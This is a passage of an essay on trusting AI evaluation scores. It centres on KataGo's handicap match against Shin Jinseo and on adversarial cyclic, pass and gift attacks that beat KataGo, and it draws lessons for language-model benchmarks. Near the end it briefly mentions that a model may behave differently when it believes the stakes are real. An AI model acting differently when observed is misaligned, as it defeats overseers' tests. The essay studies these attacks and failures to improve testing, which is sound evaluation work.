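강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that an unexpected move early in the first game led to Shin's heavy defeat. He resigned, according to 이 (2026) in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*.

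For the second game he used a strategy he had been preparing for more than a month, according to 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*. He opened with the Flying Dagger, a long sequence that programs used to misplay. He chose it because both sides now know its best moves, so it fills a large part of the board and gives the stronger player few chances to gain. A head start is harder to overcome when less of the board remains open. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing.

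In the third game KataGo opened differently, and Shin again avoided complicated fighting. He did not attack until move 80, when he built a large position from the top of the board into the centre and turned it into territory. From then on he was comfortably ahead, and he played safely and kept recounting the score.

None of this resembles a known exploit. The match reports describe no ring, and Shin's plan would make sense against any opponent who was better at fighting. *羊城晚报* also offers a psychological reason for avoiding fights. When a strong program leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent assumes that it has an answer ready. That assumption is usually safe in an ordinary game, but it is wrong in the cyclic attack, where KataGo leaves the ring undefended because it has not detected the danger.

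PC Gamer described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already won games against it in 2023. *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*, a discussion on a Go forum, also mentions an earlier two-stone win by the professional Choi Cheolhan. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) makes the narrower and more plausible claim that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

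### What a handicap win measures

A handicap win shows that the head start outweighed the difference in strength in that game. It doesn't show that the players are equal. KataGo gained points on Shin in all three games, including the two it lost, though he probably gave up some of those points on purpose for safety. Similarly, in his last match, Lee Sedol beat the South Korean program HanDol with a two-stone head start and lost to it the next day without one, as The Korea Times (2021) reported.

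In a telephone interview the day after the match, Shin said that he did not think of himself as having beaten the AI, and that an even game was still too difficult for any human (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*). He had chosen the two-stone terms himself and expected even those to be hard. He said the match had convinced him that people can narrow the gap.

The result is still surprising. The player whom Lantz interviewed estimates that FineArt, a leading Chinese program, wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals online. If Shin's chance had been only 10% in each game, he would have won at least two out of three about 3% of the time:

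$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

So Shin's real chance was probably higher. Those online games are casual, with a minute for each move, while he had hours, a prize to play for and a plan made for this opponent. Three games are too few to show how much higher, since they are compatible with a true chance of anywhere from 9% to 99%.

At the start of the third game, KataGo estimated Black's chance of winning at 99%. That estimate is for a player about as strong as KataGo, not for Shin, who had started the first game with the same advantage and lost.

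KataGo may also not have been at its best. It learns mostly from games between equal players, so it has less practice in creating the complications that a player needs when far behind. In chess, ordinary engines used to struggle when they started without a knight against a grandmaster. Versions of Leela trained for such games now often win them by setting traps that a person is likely to miss. A Go program trained in the same way might have beaten Shin. But KataGo was already popular for its handicap play in its first year, according to *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed the program.

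Whatever the exact difference, the match makes it hard to argue that KataGo's strength was an illusion. The best player in the world wanted two extra stones even after a month's preparation, yet Pelrine, an amateur who knew about the rings, beat a version of KataGo after giving it nine.

### Failing to show an ability and not having it

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone warns that a failure does not by itself show a lack of ability. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is what someone knows, and *performance*, which is what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. For example, a tired speaker can get lost in a long sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Firestone argues that people and machines often work under different constraints, and that researchers should equalise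 these before concluding that one of them lacks an ability.

His main examples come from image recognition. Some networks confidently assign a familiar label, such as the name of an animal or a tool, to a pattern that looks meaningless to people. Part of this apparent difference between networks and people came from the task, because the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and people normally don't. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen, the participants picked the right one well above chance.

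Some of the attacks on KataGo are better evidence of missing skill than others. In the pass attack, KataGo lost under a scoring rule that people don't use, after it had already won the game by human standards. The gift attack mostly stops working when KataGo searches more, so lack of thinking time is a reasonable explanation for those losses. Neither explanation fits the cyclic attack, where the danger is visible on the board and KataGo lost most of its games even with ten million visits a move. By Firestone's own standard, this looks like missing competence.

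His distinction is harder to apply to a program that searches. With unlimited time, tree search could work through the whole game, so even a program with useless networks would have perfect competence. Anyone could excuse a failure by saying that a little more search would have corrected it. The Go transformer misjudged a ring position after a short search and got it right after a longer one, and neither result is obviously the correct measure of its competence. The distinction is useful only if researchers set the amount of search before the test and say which other constraints they will remove.

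### Could the mistake be knowledge that people lack?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner considers a more generous possibility in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. Buckner discusses an experiment in which researchers altered images to fool a network, for instance into taking a dog for a cat, and then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images recognised unaltered images far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, even though people can't see them.

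So a strange failure may come from a useful feature that we can't see. Buckner suggests that some of these features are artefacts of how the network processes its input. He compares them to lens flare in a photograph. The flare isn't part of the scene, but someone who knows how lenses work can use it to tell where the sun was.

Go programs have clearly found useful features that people had missed. Move 37 looked like an error because experts undervalued something the network had learned to value. KataGo's misjudgment of the ring can't be explained this way. The rules of Go decide whether the stones are captured, whereas the label "cat" is a human convention, so one can at least ask whether a network has found a better way of dividing up images. When KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning and loses the ring a move later, it is wrong about the outcome it was trained to predict. People can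 also see the ring and count its liberties, so the attack doesn't depend on features that only the network can detect.

Buckner's idea of an artefact does fit what may be happening inside KataGo's network. If Wu is right that KataGo counts the same liberties more than once, the overcount is a by-product of a method that works nearly everywhere else. The overcount might even be useful, as lens flare is. A few channels in the network respond unusually to rings, including harmless ones, so a programmer who understood these channels might use them as a warning to search the position differently.

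### AlphaGo and insight

In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher of science Marta Halina asks a narrower question, whether AlphaGo is capable of creative problem-solving, or insight, by the standard psychologists apply to animals. They credit an animal with insight if it can solve a new problem by trying out possible actions in its mind, rather than by trial and error. Halina argues that AlphaGo meets part of this standard because its tree search builds possible futures and compares them before the program acts. But it lacks generality, because it can use its knowledge only in Go, while an animal with insight can use what it knows about one kind of situation to deal with another.

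An objector could say that the search isn't what makes the play creative, because recent KataGo networks already rate move 37 highly before any search. The networks acquired that judgement over millions of games, which looks more like trial and error than insight. Halina could answer that people's imagination also depends on long experience, and that a grandmaster also sees good moves before calculating. That seems right, so the search and the judgement have to be assessed together.

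The losses to rings show how much depends on the program's judgement. Even with a billion visits, KataGo compared an enormous number of possible futures and misjudged the ones that mattered. Halina finds that skill at Go does not carry over to other activities. It can also fail to carry over within Go, from other capturing races to rings. One can therefore credit AlphaGo with insight in one game and deny it to a similar program in another position.

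### Do people have blind spots like this?

Professionals did share some mistaken habits. The quality of their opening moves rose soon after AlphaGo appeared, so the whole profession must have been overlooking better ones. But their average mistake was small, whereas KataGo loses the game when it misjudges a ring of stones.

The chess programs that start a knight down against grandmasters are closer to an attack on people, because they have learned which traps people fall into. But they are also extremely strong players. No one has shown that a beginner-level program can regularly beat human professionals with one trick. This is only weak evidence that no such trick exists, because no one has been able to search for one the way researchers searched for KataGo's weakness. A professional would notice the pattern before playing the millions of games that such a search takes.

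Researchers have avoided this problem outside games. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan recorded people's choices in simple tasks and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained an adversary against this network, which could not learn to resist, and tested the adversary on new people. In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares to earn rewards. The adversary decided when each square would give a reward, but had to assign both squares the same number of rewards. It still got people to choose its target square about 70% of the time.

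The same method would work for Go. Networks that predict the moves of human players at a given rank already exist, and one of them could serve as the frozen victim. Any plan that beat it would then have to be tested against real players, because the plan might exploit a flaw that people don't share. Each player should face the adversary only once, or be told nothing about earlier results, because players who remember a loss could avoid repeating it. KataGo would have to face a new plan under the same conditions. If a weak adversary beat many professionals in their first game against it, there would be much less reason to think KataGo's failure is unlike human ones.

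Solved positions would allow a second comparison that doesn't depend on finding an attack. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) gives the example of awari, a board game in which people had assumed that the top two programs were almost perfect. When researchers worked out the best move in every position, they found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. Nobody can do this for a full game of Go, but exact solutions exist for some endgames and capturing races. Giving the same solved positions to people and programs would show whether they fail on different ones. If the positions included races with and without rings, it would also test whether the two abilities really occur together in people.

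## What does this mean for trusting a benchmark score?

People use benchmark scores to predict how a program will perform outside the test. KataGo's match results are strong evidence that it will keep winning ordinary games, but as the table shows, they give little reason to expect that it will beat every weak player or judge every position correctly.

| Claim about KataGo | What it needs besides a high win rate | What researchers found |
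|---|---|---|
| It will win about as often in more games against the same opponents | Enough games, with the same amount of search | True, if those opponents don't change their plans |
| It will beat professionals who play their normal game | Test opponents who play much as professionals do | True, on the evidence so far |
| It will beat every player weaker than a professional | A search for players who can exploit it | False, since a program ranked around 17 kyu won 97% of its games |
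| It can judge any race between surrounded groups | Races of every kind, including rare ones | False for many large rings |

The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook on human testing from three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), calls for separate evidence for each conclusion that people draw from a score. One of its examples is a mathematics test that decides who may take an advanced course. The school needs evidence that the course depends on the skills in the test, that students would score about the same on another set of questions, that weak writers don't lose marks for their writing, and that high scorers do better in the course. Strong evidence on one of these points doesn't make up for a lack of it on another.

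The handbook also names two ways a score can mislead. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out part of the ability. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something outside the ability affects the score. The cyclic attack exposed the first problem, because ordinary games contain too few large rings to test whether a program can handle them. The pass attack is closer to the second. KataGo lost those games because of how computer rules count dead stones, which has little to do with what most players mean by strength at Go.

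### What a thousand games can miss

Suppose that one type of position always costs a program the game, and that it comes up by chance in a share q of ordinary games. If the games are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is

$$(1 - q)^n$$

With q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.37. The weakness would never appear in about 37% of matches as long as AlphaZero's thousand games against Stockfish. About 3,000 games would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Games between the same two programs also tend to resemble each other, so the chance of missing it is probably higher.

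When the position does come up, it hardly affects the result of the match. Let a be the program's win rate in all other games and b its win rate in games with the fatal position. Its overall win rate is then

$$W = (1 - q)\,a + q\,b$$

If a is 98% and b is zero, W is 97.9%. The drop can't be more than 0.1 percentage points, whatever a is, because only one game in a thousand is affected. Over 1,000 games, chance alone typically moves a 98% win rate by about 0.4 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

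The same formula explains how KataGo went from beating everyone to losing almost every game without getting any worse. The adversary raised q from less than one in a thousand to nearly one by steering each game towards a ring, while a and b stayed the same. Any score is an average over a mix of situations, and an opponent who wants to win can change the mix.

Playing more ordinary games is an inefficient way to find such a weakness. Someone who tested KataGo on fifty positions with large rings would have found it in minutes. But that requires knowing which types of position to test, and nobody had thought to test large rings before the adversary's games.

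Benchmarks for language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are samples in the same sense. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 such benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 12.3% took all their questions from whatever data was easily available, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and only 16.0% gave a margin of error or a statistical test when comparing models.

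One of the review's examples closely resembles the missing rings. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its numbers are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on these questions wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers, which language models handle less well. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves, so current practice may be better or worse than these percentages.

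### Does it matter how a system gets the answer?

A test that rewarded playing like a professional would have penalized AlphaGo for move 37, which strong players and programs now rate as sound. This is a good reason not to require human-like solutions. But a method that works only on the test can also produce correct answers, and then the score is misleading.

The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, published by AERA, APA and NCME, gives the example of a test of mathematical reasoning. Students might get full marks by following a fixed procedure that works only on these questions. Evidence about how they found the answers is therefore important if the tester wants to conclude that they can reason. But the Standards doesn't require such evidence in every case. Many problems can be solved in several ways, and the method doesn't matter if the tester only wants to know whether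 someone can solve them.

*Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014) cites a review in which only 1.8% of papers on test validity examined how people arrived at their answers. It also describes two examples of such work. The developers of a Massachusetts test of adult reading and mathematics suspected that some people might be guessing without reading the questions, and used response times to rule this out. In another study, researchers interviewed people about a questionnaire on family support and found that those who lived alone and those who lived with others arrived at their answers by different thought processes, so the same score may not mean the same thing in both groups.

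With machines, the opposite danger is assuming that a method can't be general if it differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call this assumption *mechanistic chauvinism* in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They compare two imaginary models that add numbers correctly. One looks up each sum in a huge table of memorised answers, so it fails on any sum that isn't in the table. The other has learned a procedure that works for all numbers, though no person adds that way. Millière and Rathkopf would credit the second model with real competence at addition, because they judge competence by how general the method is.

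By this standard, KataGo's judgement of rings is faulty because it gives wrong answers, and its strangeness doesn't matter. Nobody would object to the liberty-counting method David Wu suspects the network uses if it also gave correct totals for rings.

But we can learn something from a human-like method, because we know a lot about where people succeed and fail. A Go teacher who sees a student count the liberties of one ring correctly can expect the student to manage the next one. Millière and Rathkopf point out that psychologists' experiments rest on many such assumptions about people, and that there is no prior reason to expect them to hold for language models. Such an assumption misled people about KataGo. A human with its rating would never overlook a surrounded ring for a hundred moves, so hardly anyone thought to check whether KataGo would.

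An unfamiliar method is therefore a reason to ask for more varied evidence before applying a score to situations outside the test, but not a reason to lower the score itself.

Researchers can sometimes get such evidence without looking inside the system. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) discusses language models that sort texts into researchers' categories. If a model uses the concept behind a category, seeing more of the surrounding text should help it. In a case where the extra context made the answers worse, the model had probably relied on surface features of the passage, which the added text disturbed. This evidence is indirect, since a longer text could also worsen the answers of a model that does use the concept.

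### Which abilities go together?

Words like "reasoning" cover many abilities that people expect to occur together. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should write down these expectations before they build a test. The result is a *nomological network*, a map of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. In one well-supported theory of human intelligence, for example, reasoning consists of narrower skills such as continuing a sequence, working through a syllogism and planning several steps ahead. It also tends to rise and fall with working memory and other abilities. A test that covers only one of these skills doesn't measure reasoning as a whole.

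Freiesleben considers two alternatives. Under the first, a test is valid only if the ability exists inside the test-taker and causes the score. He finds this too demanding for language models, because researchers who study their inner workings have so far mostly explained narrow behaviour, such as how a model adds numbers or stores a fact about Paris. Under the second, which is roughly the testing handbook's approach, the evidence only has to justify each conclusion drawn from a score. He objects that this leaves the ability too loosely defined. That objection is weak for a claim like "KataGo beats professionals", which needs no theory of ability, but stronger for "KataGo understands capturing races", because people can disagree about what counts as understanding.

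He would start from the human map, because users will take "reasoning" in its human sense whatever a researcher means by it, and then revise the map where models differ. KataGo, for example, can judge who is ahead without the skill at capturing races that accompanies this judgment in people. A researcher who had drawn the human map for Go and tested each link would have had a reason to set KataGo some unusual capturing races, while one who assumed the links held would have trusted the rating too much.

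There is also a statistical way to check whether tests measure a common ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes that several benchmarks for mathematical reasoning should agree with one another (*convergent validity*) and agree less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The usual model treats a system's score on benchmark j as

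$$x_j = \lambda_j f + \varepsilon_j$$

where f is the shared ability, λ<sub>j</sub> is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and ε<sub>j</sub> is everything peculiar to that benchmark. If the scores rise and fall together, f explains much of the variation.

Calculating a shared ability from several benchmarks can reveal one that measures something different from the others, but not a gap that they all share. KataGo's results against other programs agreed reasonably well with its rank on public servers, but neither tested how it handled rings of stones. A shared ability calculated from them would have had the same gap.

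### An opponent trained against the system

The most direct check is to freeze the system and train an opponent to beat it. Training the opponent has taken anywhere from 0.13% of the computation used to train the victim (the pass attack) to 467% (the attack on the Go transformer). A tester should therefore state in advance how much computation the opponent will get, how much of the system it can see, and how much the system may search. Without these details, readers can't judge how thorough an unsuccessful attack was.

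The number of attempts to find a weakness also matters. Only one of Tseng and colleagues' three adversaries could regularly beat the network from the nine rounds at 4,096 visits. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, all three would fail about 30% of the time, and it would take eight attempts to bring the chance of total failure below 5%. These figures are only illustrative, because three attempts are far too few to establish the true success rate.

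A successful attack has limits too. It proves that the system has a weakness, but doesn't show how often users will run into it.

### Varied questions and new settings

A check that takes less work is to change the question slightly and see whether the answer changes as it should. Wang and colleagues did this when they edited Go positions to break a ring. For language models, the equivalent is to reword a question or change its numbers. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites research in which controlled changes to grade-school math problems, similar to those in the widely used GSM8K set, lowered the scores of models that had done well on the originals. Bean and colleagues report that models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the originals, or something close to them, had been in their training data.

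Someone has to work out the correct answer to every variation. In Go, this can take an expert, because one stone may reverse the result. A variation can also add a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested, as happened with a test of analogies. One team found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles that require applying a change in one string of letters to another string. When two other researchers scrambled the order of the alphabet, the models did much worse, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The original team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf think that counting could explain the gap, since people can look back at the scrambled alphabet and are less affected. A separate test of counting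 would help settle the question.

A test of *transfer* goes further by moving the task to an unfamiliar setting. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* uses tasks in constructed languages, which were hard for models with strong results on established benchmarks. The paper considers a fault in the benchmarks, many of which never establish that a correct answer requires the ability in their title, more plausible than the possibility that the new tasks require a different ability. That is reasonable, but it depends on how broadly one defines reasoning. It is harder to argue that KataGo needed a different ability, because a ring of stones on a Go board follows the same rule of capture as any other group.

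Passing a transfer test is also limited evidence that an ability will carry over to other new settings. Training on attack positions helped KataGo handle many rings, but retrained adversaries still found others that beat it. How far an ability carries over depends on how different the new setting is, and there is no agreed way to measure that difference.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can sometimes check whether a network represents the information that a correct method would need, such as the number of liberties of a group. This check could reveal a weakness before any opponent finds it. It requires a good guess about what to look for and access to the network's activations, which developers of commercial models seldom give to outsiders. Nobody was searching KataGo's network for a miscount on ring-shaped groups before the adversary exploited one, and nobody has yet located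 the miscount in the network.

Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it, as with some of the chess concepts in AlphaZero. Millière and Rathkopf warn of the same problem in language models, where researchers may find a human-like feature because they were looking for one.

Even when a network uses a correct method, that method may not determine every answer. Some small networks were trained on *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Partway through training, such a network already contained a general procedure for adding, but memorised answers still interfered with it on new sums. A researcher who found the procedure at that stage and looked no further would have overestimated the network's accuracy. Inspecting a network therefore works best alongside tests of its behaviour, which show whether it fails where the inspection suggests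 it might.

### A claim no wider than the test

The easiest check is to claim only what the test supports. For KataGo, that claim might be "With 4,096 visits a move, the 2022 network is stronger than any professional in ordinary games, and nobody has tested it against an opponent trained to beat it." This would have been accurate until the first adversary appeared, and a careful reader would have seen which test was missing. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend that every benchmark define what it measures and list what it leaves out. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 78.2% gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were of terms whose meaning experts dispute.

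A narrow claim is less useful, and readers may interpret it broadly anyway. A buyer wants to know whether a model can do accounting, and "it answered 91% of these 400 questions correctly" is only a small part of the answer.

The claim should also name the version tested. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that asking a model the same question many times is easy, but that results also have to hold from one version of the model to the next. A claim about a weakness should name the version too, since the original cyclic adversary needed retraining to beat later versions of KataGo.

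### Tests without an opponent

Most tests of language models consist of fixed questions, with no opponent choosing each question to exploit the model's earlier answers. A high score is therefore a better guide to how the model will handle similar questions than to how it will handle an opponent's. The cyclic attack is no reason to distrust a translation benchmark when the user wants to translate ordinary letters. It matters more when someone gains from making the model fail, because even if only one request in a thousand causes a failure, that person can look for it and then repeat it.

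The mix of situations can also change when nobody is hostile. People who find a model reliable start giving it harder and stranger tasks, which are less like those in the test. This change is less severe than one caused by an adversary, because users don't search for the worst case, but it affects far more people.

Fixed questions can also end up in a model's training data once they are public, and developers tend to adopt whatever methods raise the score. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. They recommend keeping some questions secret and checking whether a model has already seen the others. This problem matters less in Go. KataGo could not have memorised its opponents' games in the same way, because a game leaves familiar positions within a few dozen moves.

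*Validity Without Ground Truth* adds two questions that have no close parallel in Go: whether a model acts as it says it would, and whether it behaves differently when it believes the stakes are real. A written test can't answer either question, so someone has to observe the model at work, or at least in a setting it takes for real work.

### Humanity's First Exam

The benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) combines several of these checks. It tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

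The researchers began with about 500 examples, many of them mistakes by leading models that people had shared on social media, and sorted them into 23 narrow abilities. They wrote new questions for each ability and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could answer it without special knowledge, and that a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd. The final exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, with each family built from one question that met these conditions.

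On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also counted how many families of related questions each model passed, which required it to answer the questions in a family correctly and consistently across repeated tries. By that measure the five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do given several tries and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

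Scores inevitably drop somewhat when a test requires several correct answers in a row. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 answers right, over four tries at each of four questions, only 61% of the time. The five models did much better than that, which suggests that their mistakes cluster in a few families instead of spreading evenly over all of them.

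The same five models passed every family when they got credit for any success in four tries, so they were evidently able to answer these questions but sometimes didn't. KataGo's failure on rings was more persistent, since even a billion visits did not correct it in some positions. Taking the most common of several answers may improve an unreliable model's results, but it won't help a system that makes the same mistake every time.

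Part of the exam does look more like the trouble with rings. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. If a model misreads the picture, longer reasoning may only start from the same error.

The researchers picked questions that some model had failed, rather than a random sample of simple ones, so the leading models' error rate on everyday questions is probably lower than 2% to 4%. Models on the selection panel may also be at a disadvantage, since the exam includes questions the panel got wrong but leaves out those that only other models would have failed. And with only 136 families, a single model's consistency score of 86% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

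Kelly and colleagues call their measure a model's reliability floor, but it is still an average, taken over harder conditions than usual. A determined search could find questions on which a model does worse. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes one such search, a three-week public contest that Google launched with the exam. It offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat leading models. The contest resembles training an adversary on a stated budget, except that people do the searching. They will probably find failures that a person would think of trying, so they may miss ones like the plan that beat KataGo, which no person had thought of.

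### Proofs that a computer can check

Some results can be trusted without inferring reliability from a sample. Kelly and colleagues contrast the models' simple mistakes with AI's recent work in mathematics, including a formally verified result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a formal version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Once a proof passes, we don't need to know how often the system that wrote it is right, because the whole argument has been checked.

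It also makes no difference whether the system worked as a mathematician would. Even if it produced a thousand wrong proofs before the right one, by a method no person could follow, the theorem would be just as certain. No one can check a quiet Go move such as move 37 the way they can check a proof.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. If a definition in Lean differs slightly from the usual one, the computer will correctly verify a different theorem. This is a smaller version of the problem of checking whether an exam measures what it is supposed to measure, but here experts can settle the question by reading a few definitions.

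Sampling matters again when the claim is about the system that proved a theorem rather than the theorem itself. To predict whether the system will prove the next theorem, we need to know which problems it tried, who chose them and how many it failed to solve. A company that publishes a hundred verified proofs might have attempted 110 problems or 10,000. The proofs would be equally sound either way, but the system's success rate would be 91% in the first case and 1% in the second.
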